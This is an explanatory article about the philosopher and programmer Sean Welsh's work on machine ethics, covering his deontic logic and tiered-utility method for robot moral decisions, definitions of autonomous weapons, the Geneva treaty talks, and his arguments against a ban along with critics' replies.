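# Sean Welsh on machine ethics and the regulation of autonomous weapons

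## Sean Welsh's career, their book, and the debate over autonomous weapons

Sean Welsh is a philosopher and software developer who works on machine ethics, the study of how to make machines choose morally right actions and what we can learn about ethics by trying. Much of Welsh's work concerns machines that use force on people, particularly autonomous weapons, which can find or attack targets without a human operator. Welsh believes programmers can specify, code and test moral rules much as they do other software. Welsh opposes a general ban on autonomous weapons and wants governments to decide by regulation where humans must keep control.

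### A programmer with a philosophy degree

Welsh took a first degree in philosophy at the University of New South Wales and has worked extensively in software. The author note to Welsh's *Ethics and Security Automata* (2017) lists British Telecommunications, the Australian phone company Telstra and the credit-rating firm Fitch Ratings among their employers. It also says that Welsh worked briefly as a political adviser to Warren Entsch, who represented Leichhardt in the Australian parliament.

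Welsh's political job influenced their thinking about ethics. In Bartneck's podcast episode *The Good Robot* (2020), Welsh described writing minutes and a daily press release in Canberra, and watching question time, the most heavily reported hour of the parliamentary week. Welsh estimated that about four in five government bills pass without argument, but anyone who sees only question time will think politics is constant conflict. Welsh thinks morality is much the same. People hear about moral dilemmas because storytellers need conflict, but every day they make moral choices that no one would dispute, such as turning up on time or not parking in the middle of the road.

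Welsh concludes that robot designers should start with what is morally obvious and leave questions about abortion and runaway trams for later. On this view, a robot that stacks the dishwasher on request has made a moral decision, though a dull one that a rabbi, a priest and an imam would all accept. It is less clear whether the use of force offers as many easy cases as housework, and the comparison with parliament can't settle that question.

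Welsh's doctoral thesis at the University of Canterbury in Christchurch, New Zealand, *Exploratory moral code* (2019), develops a logic for coding duties and a way of ranking them when they clash. Routledge published Welsh's book earlier, in November 2017. A note under their later review of *Army of None* (2018), a study of autonomous weapons by the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre, still described Welsh as a postgraduate student. The book therefore reports on research that was still in progress, and the thesis is the later statement of the method.

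Welsh later wrote *An Introduction to Ethics in Robotics and AI* (2020) with the business ethicist Christoph Lütge, the roboticist Alan Wagner and Christoph Bartneck, who studies how people interact with robots and hosted the podcast. They wrote it over five days in Singapore in February 2019, using a method called a "book sprint". The textbook includes a chapter on military uses of AI. The four set out to represent conflicting views fairly, so a sentence in it isn't necessarily Welsh's own opinion.

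### *Ethics and Security Automata*

Welsh uses the term "security automata" for robots and AI programs that have security functions, and asks four questions about them. Can they make correct moral decisions to use force on humans? If they can, should people use them that way? Will they raise or lower the total risk to humans? What regulation is appropriate? Answering yes to the first question does not require answering yes to the second, because someone could accept that a machine would decide well and still think it wrong to hand over the decision.

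Besides weapons, Welsh covers police robots and civilian robots with everyday security duties, including childcare. A childcare robot is not a weapon, but it may have to use force, such as taking hold of a toddler to stop them running into the road. Booksellers' subject terms for the paperback of *Ethics and Security Automata* (2021) include a bar robot and a speeding camera.

The book's standard of success is the "reasonable person" test. Lawyers use the reasonable person, an imaginary citizen of ordinary good sense, to decide cases that no statute spells out. Talking to Bartneck, Welsh compared this imaginary person to the filler a decorator pushes into cracks in a wall, and estimated that about nine tenths of law depends on it. Passing such tests would show that a machine can follow the spirit of a law as well as its letter. Because the tests are separate cases, an engineer could also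 measure the machine's competence, but only on the cases tested, and the next case may be unlike any of them.

In the same podcast, Welsh called reproducing reasonableness in AI an extraordinarily difficult problem and guessed that it would take 40 or 50 years. Welsh compared it to finding longitude at sea, which took some two centuries of well-funded efforts before navigators had two working methods by the time of Captain Cook. Five years later, in Quillette's *Robot Ethics and Colonial Legacies with Sean Welsh* (2025), Welsh sounded more confident about one part of the problem, citing a language model's passing the bar exam as evidence that machines can understand the law. Answering written exam questions is still some way from applying the law to what a robot's cameras pick up.

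Law is central here because Welsh also uses it to decide whose morality a machine should have. In Welsh's view, a robot going to New Zealand should do whatever would stand up in a New Zealand court. Welsh told Bartneck that this settles perhaps a quarter or a third of ethics without controversy, including all the serious prohibitions, such as those on murder and kidnapping.

The chapters are ordered like the stages of a software project. The book opens with an introduction, "Concepts" and "Method", followed by "Requirements", the stage where developers write down what a program has to do. Next are "Solution Design" and four chapters on development, which cover tests of specific norms, the representation of knowledge, cases about basic physical needs, and cases about fairness and autonomy. The last three chapters are "Moral Variation", "Testing" and "Production", the programmer's word for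 software in actual use.

Requirements come early because Welsh thinks the dispute is about them. People have to agree on a specification for a moral robot before anyone can sensibly build one, and Welsh hopes that trying to write it would clarify the argument among humans. Welsh compares moral variation to the choice of languages in a database product shipped worldwide. The robot would have a common core of rules plus local settings, such as not serving pork in a rabbi's house.

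Independent reviews of the book are hard to find. Routledge's page for *Ethics and Security Automata* has two warm endorsements, from Jai Galliott, a lecturer in cyber security at the Australian Defence Force Academy, and Peter Boltuc, a philosopher at the University of Illinois Springfield. In *Regulating Lethal and Harmful Autonomy* (2019), a short paper containing two draft treaty texts, Welsh thanks Galliott, among others, for helpful discussions of autonomous weapons. The endorsements indicate that two specialists found the book clear, but they are not evidence that its method works.

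### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In that 2019 paper Welsh borrows a plain definition of autonomy from the roboticist George Bekey: a machine is autonomous if it can operate for a protracted period without a human operator. Nothing in this requires free will or even much intelligence. Welsh then asks which jobs the machine does alone. Many weapons steer themselves, and hardly anyone objects. What people object to is autonomy in the "critical functions" of targeting, of which Welsh lists three:

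- defining targets, meaning deciding which classes of object the weapon may attack;
- selecting a target, meaning sensing a particular object, confirming that it fits the definition and aiming at it;
- engaging the target, meaning firing on it or otherwise using force against it.

Welsh defines an autonomous weapons system (AWS) as one that performs at least one of these without a human. Diplomats more often use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Welsh drops "lethal" to cover weapons that injure without killing.

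By this definition, autonomous weapons are old. A naval mine sits in the water until a passing ship sets it off. The people who made and laid it decided what kind of object would trigger it, but no one chooses the particular ship or gives the order to fire. Welsh counts the crude mines of the American Civil War as autonomous weapons for the same reason. A modern example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that ships carry as a last defence against incoming missiles. Missiles arrive too fast for a sailor to approve each burst, so the gun selects and engages targets by itself.

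Campaigners tend to have newer machines in mind. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) describes weapons that, once activated, use software and data from cameras, radar or heat sensors to identify a target, then fire without human approval or review. A mine also fits parts of that description. States disagree about the definition too. Reviewing Scharre, Welsh noted that a House of Lords report had criticised the British Ministry of Defence for using a definition out of line with everyone else's, and that China's was also unusual. A ban that used Welsh's definition would cover mines and ships' guns unless it exempted them, but one limited to weapons able to define their own targets would have covered nothing in existence, as far as Welsh knew in 2019.

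### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, binds users of these weapons as it binds users of any other. Distinction, one of two IHL duties that come up constantly, requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones. The destruction of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, an example that Bartneck and colleagues use, was a failure of distinction. A missile crew shot down the passenger aircraft with a human-operated launcher that had no equipment for querying an aircraft's identity.

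Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. The civilian harm from an attack must not be "excessive" compared with the concrete military advantage. IHL does not define "excessive" precisely, and no formula converts civilian lives into military advantage. Officers estimate both the harm and the advantage, often with advice from lawyers and other specialists. States must also review a new weapon before they field it to check that its users can comply with the law. Diplomats call this duty Article 36 review, after the clause of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that contains it.

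Bartneck and colleagues place both duties on the weapon itself, writing that an AWS must be able to distinguish combatants and calculate proportionality. That can't be right for every weapon Welsh's definition covers. A naval mine can't calculate proportionality, so the people who decide where to lay it and what will set it off have to judge that beforehand.

### In the loop, and in the wider loop

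The talk about "loops" concerns how much of that judgment a person can exercise in advance and how much has to happen at the moment of attack. With a human in the loop, the machine selects a target, but a person must approve the attack before the weapon uses force. For example, according to Bartneck and colleagues, the American Patriot air-defence system can select an incoming missile by itself, but an operator has to press a button to confirm the launch. Military writers add a middle case, a human on the loop, who watches the weapon work and can stop it but need not approve each shot. An officer supervising a ship's close-in gun may be in that position.

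A human in the wider loop sets or approves what the weapon may attack before anyone activates it, and does not have to approve each attack afterwards. Welsh takes the idea from a 2015 report by two Dutch government advisory bodies. The table applies the three critical functions to the weapons discussed by Welsh and by Bartneck and colleagues.

| Weapon | Defines the class of target | Selects the target | Engages it |
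|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile battery | Human | Machine | Human confirms the launch |
| Naval mine | Human | Machine | Machine |
| Phalanx close-in gun | Human | Machine | Machine |
| Harpy, a loitering missile that attacks radars | Human | Machine | Machine |
| "Fully autonomous" weapon (none known in 2019) | Machine | Machine | Machine |

Only the Patriot has a human in the narrow loop, but every weapon in the table except the last has one in the wider loop. Diplomats call the standard they are looking for "meaningful human control". The phrase could refer to either loop, so states can endorse it while disagreeing about almost every weapon in the middle of the table.

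### The talks in Geneva and the campaign for a treaty

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty to which states attach protocols on particular weapons. There are five protocols, including one on mines and booby traps and one that bans blinding lasers, and one on autonomous weapons could become the sixth. Welsh's two drafts are attempts to write the core of such a protocol.

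The CCW works by consensus, so one government can stop a proposal that all the others accept. According to Human Rights Watch, India, Israel, Russia and the United States have most often used this rule to prevent negotiations on a binding treaty. In November 2026, the convention's 128 parties met in Geneva and again could not agree on a mandate to negotiate, as Ziegler reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to Stanciuc in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), and the talks will continue until 2028.

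The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block a resolution. In December 2024 it passed one on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3 (Belarus, North Korea and Russia), with 15 abstentions. The resolution led to a meeting in New York in May 2025, which 96 countries attended. The vote shows that concern is widespread, but the resolution doesn't commit the states that build the weapons to anything.

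The best-known advocate of a treaty is the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 non-governmental organisations in 70 countries. Human Rights Watch and Jody Williams helped to found it. Williams shared a Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign that led to the treaty against anti-personnel landmines. The coalition's name is contentious. Bartneck and colleagues cite two philosophers, Gert-Jan Lokhorst and Jeroen van den Hoven, who called the phrase "killer robots" an "insidious rhetorical trick".

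The coalition, often described as wanting a ban, now calls for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Human Rights Watch says that civil society groups, the International Committee of the Red Cross and many governments support a version that would prohibit weapons that operate without meaningful human control and weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal, under rules to keep them under such control. In 2025, Human Rights Watch reported that more than 120 countries favoured negotiating a treaty. The campaign's own count during the November 2026 conference was lower, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Both tallies come from campaigners and may not measure the same thing.

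In 2018 Welsh sorted the participants into three groups. Some, such as Britain, thought existing IHL was sufficient. Others, including Austria, Brazil and the Holy See, wanted a ban, and China had just declared support for some kind of ban. The rest wanted rules written specifically for autonomous weapons. Welsh belongs to this last group, and so broadly does Scharre, who argued for restraint without a complete ban. Welsh's review was admiring, and its one complaint was that Scharre had been a little dismissive of AI's ability to make moral decisions.

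## How Welsh would program moral decisions into a robot

In the doctoral thesis, Welsh works out in detail how a machine could make moral decisions. The method comes from ordinary programming. A programmer collects moral problems with agreed answers, writes code until the machine gets them all right, then adds more problems.

### From test cases to duties

In test-driven development, software developers write the test first and keep working on the code until it passes. Welsh combines this method with "psychometric AI", the practice of judging machines by tests, as psychologists judge people. In one easy case that Welsh described to Bartneck, a robot must decide whether to empty the bedpan of a sick man who can't get to the toilet. Obviously it should, but the programmer also has to give the robot a reason, which takes far more work to write down than the answer.

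Welsh thinks that to reason morally, a robot must at least classify what is in front of it, know what its actions will cause, and evaluate the results as good or bad. He represents all three steps with directed acyclic graphs, diagrams of points and arrows in which no path loops back to its start. For the bedpan, one arrow might run from "robot empties bedpan" to "patient is clean", and another from there to "good". A second path would run from "robot does nothing" to "bad". The programmer then converts the graphs into statements of logic and mathematics that a computer can process.

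Some of those statements have to be about duties. Bartneck and colleagues give the example of a robot that tickets speeding drivers. Its input is a number plate and whether the car was speeding. Its one rule is that if a driver is speeding, the robot is obligated to issue that driver a ticket. In symbols the rule might look like this (a reconstruction, not Welsh's own notation):

∀x (Speeding(x) → Obligated(robot, issue-ticket, x))

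Logics of duty are called deontic, and this one is "non-modal". Modal deontic logics put a special operator, usually written O, in front of a whole sentence to mean "it is obligatory that". Welsh's "deontic predicate logic" has no such operator. It treats being obligated as a relation, like owning something or being taller than someone, so ordinary logic can handle it. This helps when duties clash. In the standard modal system, a duty to do something and a duty not to do it form a contradiction, from which you can prove anything. In the non-modal version they are two facts about the robot, and a program can hold both while it works out which matters more.

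Welsh calls such duties "reactive", meaning that they arise as soon as the facts match a rule. They resemble the "prima facie duties" of the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that people have many separate duties, such as keeping promises and helping others, and that each one binds unless a weightier one overrides it. Bartneck and colleagues imagine a waterproof robot on its way to post a letter when a toddler slips into a stream a metre deep. The robot now has a duty to post the letter and a duty to rescue the toddler, and nothing so far ranks one above the other.

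### Ranking duties that clash

Welsh ranks actions using a relation written ≻, meaning "is better than". The rules of the logic establish which duties apply, and a separate calculation outside the logic ranks the actions those duties require. The top-ranked action is the robot's duty all things considered. This division keeps the logic simple, but it also means the logic cannot prove that the ranking is right. Disputes about the robot's ethics will mostly be about the ranking.

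Enough minor benefits can outweigh a life if a robot ranks outcomes in the obvious way, by scoring them. Suppose, as Bartneck and colleagues do, that saving the toddler is worth 1,000,000 and delivering a letter on time is worth 1. A robot with one letter to deliver would rescue the toddler, but a robot driving a truck with 1,000,001 letters would drive on. Raising the toddler's score only increases the number of letters needed to outweigh it.

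Welsh's solution is tiered utility. Each benefit or harm has a "moral force", which is a simple estimate of its size, and belongs to one of six tiers of interests:

1. fairness
2. autonomy
3. basic physical needs
4. basic social needs
5. exploration
6. wants

The tiers have "lexical priority", a term from the political philosopher John Rawls. It works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. A strict version, again a reconstruction, would give each action six scores, f₁ to f₆, and define the ordering this way:

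a ≻ b if and only if fₖ(a) > fₖ(b), where k is the first tier on which a and b differ.

If the toddler's life is a basic physical need and getting letters on time is a want, no number of letters can outweigh the toddler. In his summary of the thesis, Welsh lists the tiers in this order but doesn't say how strictly it applies. Rawls thought a lexical order, in which the higher tier always comes first, could only be an approximation that holds under special conditions.

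### The trolley and the surgeon

Two well-known puzzles are harder than the toddler and the letter. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to another track, where it will kill one. In the other, a surgeon can save five patients by killing one person and transplanting the organs. A robot that only counted lives would divert the trolley and kill for the organs, since both trade one life for five, but many people who would divert the trolley would be appalled by the surgeon.

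Welsh told Bartneck that the main difference between the two cases is risk. Welsh assumes that everyone on the tracks has freely accepted the danger, so the aim is to limit the damage, and five lives outweigh one. The surgeon's victim is an innocent person who never accepted any danger, so Welsh considers killing them unfair. Innocence is hard to define for a computer, but Welsh thinks a programmer can start by recording as true or false whether the person assumed the risk. The table reconstructs how the tiers could turn that answer into different verdicts.

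| | Diverting the trolley | Killing one patient for organs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the one who dies accept the risk? | Yes | No |
| Fairness (tier 1) | Acting is no worse than doing nothing | Acting is worse |
| Basic physical needs (tier 3) | Five lives against one | Five lives against one, but tier 1 has already decided |
| Verdict | Divert | Do not operate |

The verdict depends heavily on the first row. If the person on the side track is a child who wandered onto the railway, fairness rules out throwing the switch, and five people die. Some people would accept that verdict, but others would still divert the trolley, so they need a different explanation of why the surgery is wrong.

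The doctrine of double effect offers one, based on intention. Roughly, it permits an act with a good and a bad effect if the harm is neither the goal nor the means to it, and the good is large enough. The death on the side track is a side effect, whereas the surgeon uses the patient's body to save the others. Programmers can code this too. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) formalises the doctrine in a modal logic and simulates scenarios that researchers had used to test whether people follow the principle. The two accounts give different answers in a third puzzle, where a bystander can stop the trolley by pushing a large man off a footbridge. If the man is a railway worker who accepted the dangers of the job, assumed risk alone gives no reason to spare him, but double effect does.

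Welsh has another principle in reserve for him. The moral theory behind the code, "triple theory ++", includes Immanuel Kant's injunction against treating a person as a "mere means". It extends a theory that Derek Parfit defended in 2011, which combined three traditions:

- Henry Sidgwick's consequentialism, which judges acts by their results and from which Welsh takes moral force;
- Kant's ethics, which also supplies the test of whether everyone could follow the same rule;
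- T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, in which right acts follow principles that no one could reasonably reject.

The "++" stands for three additions Welsh takes from Rawls: lexical priority, a floor constraint (a minimum that no one should fall below) and a "local" veil of ignorance. Behind a veil of ignorance, people judge a rule without knowing which of those affected they will be. Welsh also draws on psychologists such as Abraham Maslow, best known for his hierarchy of human needs, to add detail about what people need.

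Welsh says the code gives this theory only "tentative" support. That seems right, since Welsh wrote the code to pass the test cases. Someone could probably make a rival theory with as many parts fit the same cases. Cases that other people chose after the code was finished would provide better evidence.

### Local law first

Welsh's advice to anyone building a robot now is more modest than the thesis. He says the robot should avoid moral questions beyond local law, obvious chores and a few household settings. He gave Bartneck the example of a pregnant fifteen-year-old who asks the household robot whether to have an abortion. The robot should reply, like Stevens, the butler in *The Remains of the Day*, that it regrets it can't be of assistance, and suggest that she talk to her mother.

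Welsh gave Quillette the same advice in 2025 when asked about aligning AI with human values. He said philosophers have never agreed on whose values are right, whereas the law is already written down. But the law doesn't cover even Welsh's easy cases. In most common-law countries a passer-by has no general duty to rescue a stranger's child, so a robot that merely obeyed the law could leave the toddler in the stream and post its letter. Legal reasoning can also become outdated. In *Deontic Logic Reified*, a paper on a logic of duties for web data, Robaldo warns about replicating past patterns of reasoning that people may no longer find ethically acceptable.

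Welsh holds designers, or the companies that employ them, responsible for what a robot does. Welsh told Bartneck that the robot is "a puppet on a string". This includes robots that learn, because someone chose the training data and the design of the neural network. Welsh would hold a machine morally responsible only if it had feelings, interests and a conscious self, and nobody knows how to build such a machine. As Bartneck and colleagues note, many writers treat making moral decisions and being responsible for them as inseparable. Welsh separates the two, and so can accept that a machine makes moral decisions while still holding its makers responsible.

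Bartneck objected that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do in such a complicated world, so a programmer might reasonably refuse the blame. Welsh agreed that the difficulty was huge and expected insurance to manage the liability, as carmakers were already arranging. Insurance settles who pays, but leaves open whether a programmer who took every reasonable precaution did anything wrong.

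Driverless cars are a good test of the law-first approach, since most of their morality is traffic law. Welsh told Bartneck that driving is technically hard but morally easy, because the rules of the road already exist and the difficulty is sensing what is on it. Welsh's example was a fatal Uber crash in which, as Welsh understood it, the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian as the car approached. Waymo's record since then mostly supports Welsh. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports the company's own analysis, which found that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Fortune also reported that California had barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways that month, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway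 patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says that no collisions or injuries resulted. In that situation, a driver has to understand why a patrol car is in the way as well as detect it. Some sensing problems also involve moral choices. Bartneck pointed out that Uber's engineers had made the car tolerate some uncertainty, because a car that braked whenever it was unsure would go nowhere. Welsh called this a tuning problem, but whoever sets the threshold is deciding how much danger pedestrians should face.

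### Seventy cases in a closed world

Welsh's code has never had to handle a real setting such as a street. Welsh told Bartneck that it works on about 70 test cases, all in a closed world, where someone gives the program a complete description and the program assumes that nothing else matters. Welsh calls this "all things represented". Closed-world programs usually treat anything missing from the description as false. In the trolley case, then, if someone forgets to record that the worker on the side track accepted the risk, the robot will treat the worker as an innocent bystander and let five people die.

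Outside the closed world, Welsh said, the problem might involve a trapeze and a spike instead of a switch and a railway line. People cope with such surprises partly because they feel pleasure, pain, disgust and anger. A robot feels none of these, so a programmer has to represent dozens of such concepts explicitly, any of which might matter in a particular case. Welsh therefore expected coding the reasonable person to take 40 or 50 years.

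Even within the 70 cases, someone has to supply the right answers. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim criticise a system by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson that also builds on Ross's duties and learns its principles from ethicists' judgments about particular cases. They argue that moral intuitions vary with irrelevant details of the situation, and that professional ethicists' intuitions seem to be no better than anyone else's. The system is also no help where the ethicists disagree. Welsh avoids some of this by starting with cases that nobody disputes, such as the bedpan, but in the surgeon and trolley cases the code can only reproduce a contested judgment.

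Hooker and Kim would instead derive rules from consistency. They test whether a person could still act on a reason if everyone else acted on it too. Stealing a watch because no one is guarding it fails this test, because the shop would then lock up its watches. The test doesn't require a vote, but a machine applying it would need some way to get an honest statement of the thief's reasons.

Hooker and Kim also object to the use of weights, and Welsh has a better reply to this than the Andersons do. Suppose a company could please ten thousand shareholders by sending an innocent manager to prison. If each shareholder's gain scores 1, the system must score the violation of the manager's autonomy at −10,001 to prevent the imprisonment. With one shareholder, −2 would be enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the weight given to the manager's autonomy should depend on the number of shareholders.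 In Welsh's scheme it doesn't have to, because fairness and autonomy rank above the shareholders' wants.

But the strict priority that solves the mail-truck problem, where enough letters could outweigh a toddler under plain scores, also means that no number of toddlers can outweigh the smallest unfairness. A robot might be giving out medicine to a queue of people with mild complaints when ten others arrive who will die without immediate treatment. If letting them jump the queue is even slightly unfair, the robot has to make them wait. A defender of the tiers could say that true fairness puts urgent need first, or that so small an unfairness has no moral force. Either reply might save the ten, but the programmer would then be weighing fairness against lives while assigning the scores, and the tiers were supposed to have already settled how the two compare.

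The second tier has a similar problem. Ranking autonomy above physical needs fits the case of an adult who refuses a blood transfusion for religious reasons. But if grabbing the arm of someone about to step in front of a car violates their autonomy, the ranking seems wrong in that case. Hooker and Kim answer that the pedestrian planned to cross when no cars were coming, so pulling them back doesn't interfere with the plan. Tiered utility needs definitions this careful for every tier, because a mistake in a high tier overrides everything below it.

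### What language models have changed

When Welsh finished the thesis in 2019, getting a computer to understand an ordinary moral situation was still a large part of the problem. *alignment is proven tractable* (2026), a forum post, argues that earlier thinking about AI risk assumed nobody could convey their values to a computer, and that language models have ended that assumption. The post distinguishes a tractable problem from a solved one. But a current model can read a description of the bedpan or the stream and explain why the robot should help, without anyone drawing a graph. Welsh's figure of 40 or 50 years now looks much too long for cases described in writing.

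Robots have gained less. Welsh told Quillette in 2025 that practical common sense was still very hard to encode, and cited a $250,000 robot that had taken 45 minutes to fold a basket of laundry. Persuasive answers may also be wrong. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes a preprint study in which people rated language models' answers to moral quandaries as highly trustworthy, but advises against turning to the models for moral guidance.

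Language models also lack the most useful feature of Welsh's design, a ranking that anyone can read. Someone who thinks Welsh ranks autonomy too high can find its place in the list and dispute it. Welsh told Quillette that ChatGPT has the ideology of a California Democrat, and that one can do business with a California Democrat. That may be true, but ChatGPT's outlook came from training, and there is no list of tiers to inspect.

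Work on explicit rules has continued alongside language models. *OLG++* (Dasgupta, Stephens and Gupta, 2025) represents legal obligations as graphs, as Welsh does, and adds markings for time, place, exceptions and which rule takes precedence. Its demonstration uses food-business regulations and lets a user query the graph with legal questions. Ghosh and Smith's *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* models an autonomous system's obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions, then uses model checking to search the system's possible behaviour for violations. This could cover more situations than a list of test cases, but only those the model represents.

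Winfield (2025), a robot-ethics researcher, described in a talk how a robot could predict consequences by carrying a simulator, the kind of program engineers already use to test robot code. The robot would simulate the results of its own and others' actions, then apply a built-in rule against letting humans come to harm. With the simulator, a programmer wouldn't need to draw every causal arrow by hand. *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (2025) reviews progress on separate parts of moral reasoning but finds that a unified architecture is still missing.

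A contributor to the University of Liverpool's *Robotics and Autonomous Systems Series* argues that a logic for legal duties should expose conflicts rather than settle them, so that civil institutions can resolve them with authority. The proposed program lists every reasonable ruling and leaves the choice to those institutions. This suits Welsh's advice to follow the law better than his ≻ ordering does. A robot beside a stream can't wait for a court, so the institutions would have to rule on such conflicts in advance.

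An engineer could now combine the two kinds of system by using a language model to turn a scene into statements and explicit rules to decide what to do. The decision would then depend on whether the statements were accurate. If the model wrongly recorded that the surgeon's patient had accepted the risk, Welsh's tiers would allow the operation.

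## Welsh's arguments against a ban, and the replies

Welsh made the case against a ban in two short articles for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. In August 2015 Welsh explained why they had not signed an open letter calling for a ban, and in November 2017 they described three ways that military robots could save lives. The most relevant objections come from critics who were mostly writing about autonomous weapons in general, some of them before Welsh.

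### The open letter of 2015

On 28 July 2015, AI researchers published a letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped to launch the letter, wrote in his 2022 essay *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 others eventually signed it. The signatories mainly feared an arms race. Autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so they argued that the weapons would become cheap, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and reach terrorists and dictators. They also feared that AI weapons would tarnish their field.

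One of the three complaints in Welsh (2015), *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots*, was that the ban would cover only offensive weapons. Welsh suspected that campaigners had left out defensive systems, such as Patriot and Phalanx, because they accepted that governments would not give up systems they had spent billions on. Toby Walsh (2015), an AI professor who helped to publish the letter, confirmed in The Conversation that the signatories did not object to defensive weapons. Toby Walsh was replying to Jai Galliott, who later endorsed Welsh's book, and not to Welsh. Galliott (2015), in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*, had pointed out that nobody objects to defensive guns of this kind on Australian warships.

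It is hard to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. Toby Walsh's own example of a robot that can kill without human help is the SGR-A1, a sentry gun in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea. It guards a border, which sounds defensive, but it shoots people. Russell instead distinguishes weapons by their target, and leaves anti-missile systems out of the argument because they don't aim at humans. This distinction is closer to what worries people, although some anti-missile systems can also fire at aircraft, which often have crews.

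Welsh also thought the signatories had forgotten AI's military origins. If military work tarnishes a field, Welsh wrote, then AI was "born tarnished", since Alan Turing broke codes at Bletchley Park for military intelligence. Welsh added that the Israeli military partly funded Daniel Kahneman's research on fast and slow thinking, which has taught us a good deal about how people reason. These examples show that military money can produce useful science, but not that scientists should build any particular weapon. Chemistry and biology have military histories too, yet in 1966, as Russell recounts, American chemists and biologists warned President Johnson that biological weapons would become cheap weapons of mass extermination. President Nixon renounced them three years later.

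### Research instead of withdrawal

Welsh's remaining complaint is the only one they gave as a reason for not signing. It can be set out as an argument:

1. There are serious objections to autonomous weapons that the letter leaves out. Robots can't tell civilians from fighters or judge proportionality, and no one can hold them responsible. They make war cheaper to start, they erode martial valour, and they should not be making the decision to kill.
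2. AI and robotics researchers are the people best placed to deal with these problems.
3. The letter asks those researchers to withdraw from the work.
4. So they should not sign it.

The third premise overstates what the signatories asked for. They said AI could make battlefields safer, especially for civilians, without creating new tools for killing people. A researcher could sign the letter and still study whether a machine can recognise a surrender, but not build an offensive weapon that uses that research.

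The second premise is true of only some of the objections. Distinction and proportionality are partly engineering problems, but expertise in robotics doesn't help much with whether a machine should decide to kill. Solving the engineering problems could even strengthen another objection. A government with reliable robots would risk fewer of its own soldiers, so it might go to war more readily.

The first step in Welsh's alternative to a ban is for AI researchers to study the Australian Defence Force's manual on the law of armed conflict, which describes duties to limit suffering and protect cultural property as well as rules about shooting. Welsh preferred it to the American manuals because, they said, the United States had not signed the Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions or the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Welsh was wrong about the latter convention, to which the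 United States is a party.

Welsh proposed that researchers then find out which of a soldier's functions a machine could perform and at what risk, so that governments can base policy on "hard data derived from experiments". This is sensible, but Welsh also advised researchers who prove that a machine can't do a task to design a better machine that can. That advice makes it difficult for the research to conclude that machines can't perform a function.

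Christof Heyns, a leading critic of autonomous weapons, suggested what such an experiment might look like. He was a South African lawyer and the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, an independent expert who reports on unlawful killings. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) imagined a kind of Turing test in which experts look at the results of attacks and try to tell whether a human or a machine chose the targets. A machine that consistently matched or beat humans would count as targeting properly.

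An experiment like this could measure error rates, but people would still have to agree on how low those rates should be. Heyns thought machines should face closer scrutiny than the average soldier. The philosopher Robert Sparrow is stricter, suggesting in *Robots and Respect* that the right standard may be perfection where attackers kill civilians deliberately or negligently. Soldiers who wrongly kill two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse themselves by saying that other soldiers kill three.

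That seems too strict when an attack will go ahead anyway and the only choice is whether a human or a machine carries it out. The third civilian then has an excellent reason to prefer the machine. Sparrow replies that a preference between two threats is not meaningful consent. He is right about consent, but a commander choosing between two lawful ways of attacking should still pick the one that kills fewer bystanders.

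### Bombs, rooms and safe zones

The second article, *Three ways robots can save lives in war* (Welsh 2017), was published on 13 November 2017. Its central claim is that if robots can perform a lawful military function more precisely than humans and with less risk of error, it is "arguably right to let them do it". Welsh admitted that this was a big technical "if", and hoped that machine ethics would help to meet that condition.

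The first example is bomb disposal robots, and as Welsh says, no one objects to them. But people operate most of them remotely, and they don't attack anyone, so someone who wanted to ban every autonomous weapon could still support them without contradiction.

Clearing buildings is a more relevant example. Welsh notes that in the Second World War, soldiers entering houses died when they picked up whisky bottles or cigarette packets rigged to explode. Islamic State fighters have disguised booby traps as bricks and stones. A robot with small versions of airport luggage sensors might detect the wiring. Welsh also expects later robots to carry weapons and clear rooms of fighters waiting in ambush. That task differs from detecting booby traps because a family may be hiding in the next room.

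The computer scientist Noel Sharkey had already argued, in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), that robots lacked three things they would need to tell civilians from combatants: good enough sensors, common sense about what is happening around them, and a definition of a civilian. A computer can carry out any procedure that someone can write down, but nobody has defined a civilian in terms a program could use. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and the 1977 protocol defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Sharkey gives the Harpy as an example of a weapon that follows a definition too literally, because it can't tell whether an enemy radar is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school.

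Technology has weakened part of this objection. Sharkey expected machines to achieve at most limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years. But according to Russell, software in self-driving cars could track people and vehicles in video by 2015. Modern systems also learn categories from examples, so they don't need a written definition. This is a problem for Welsh because a learned classifier might recognise civilians better than any written rule but give an investigator much less to inspect afterwards.

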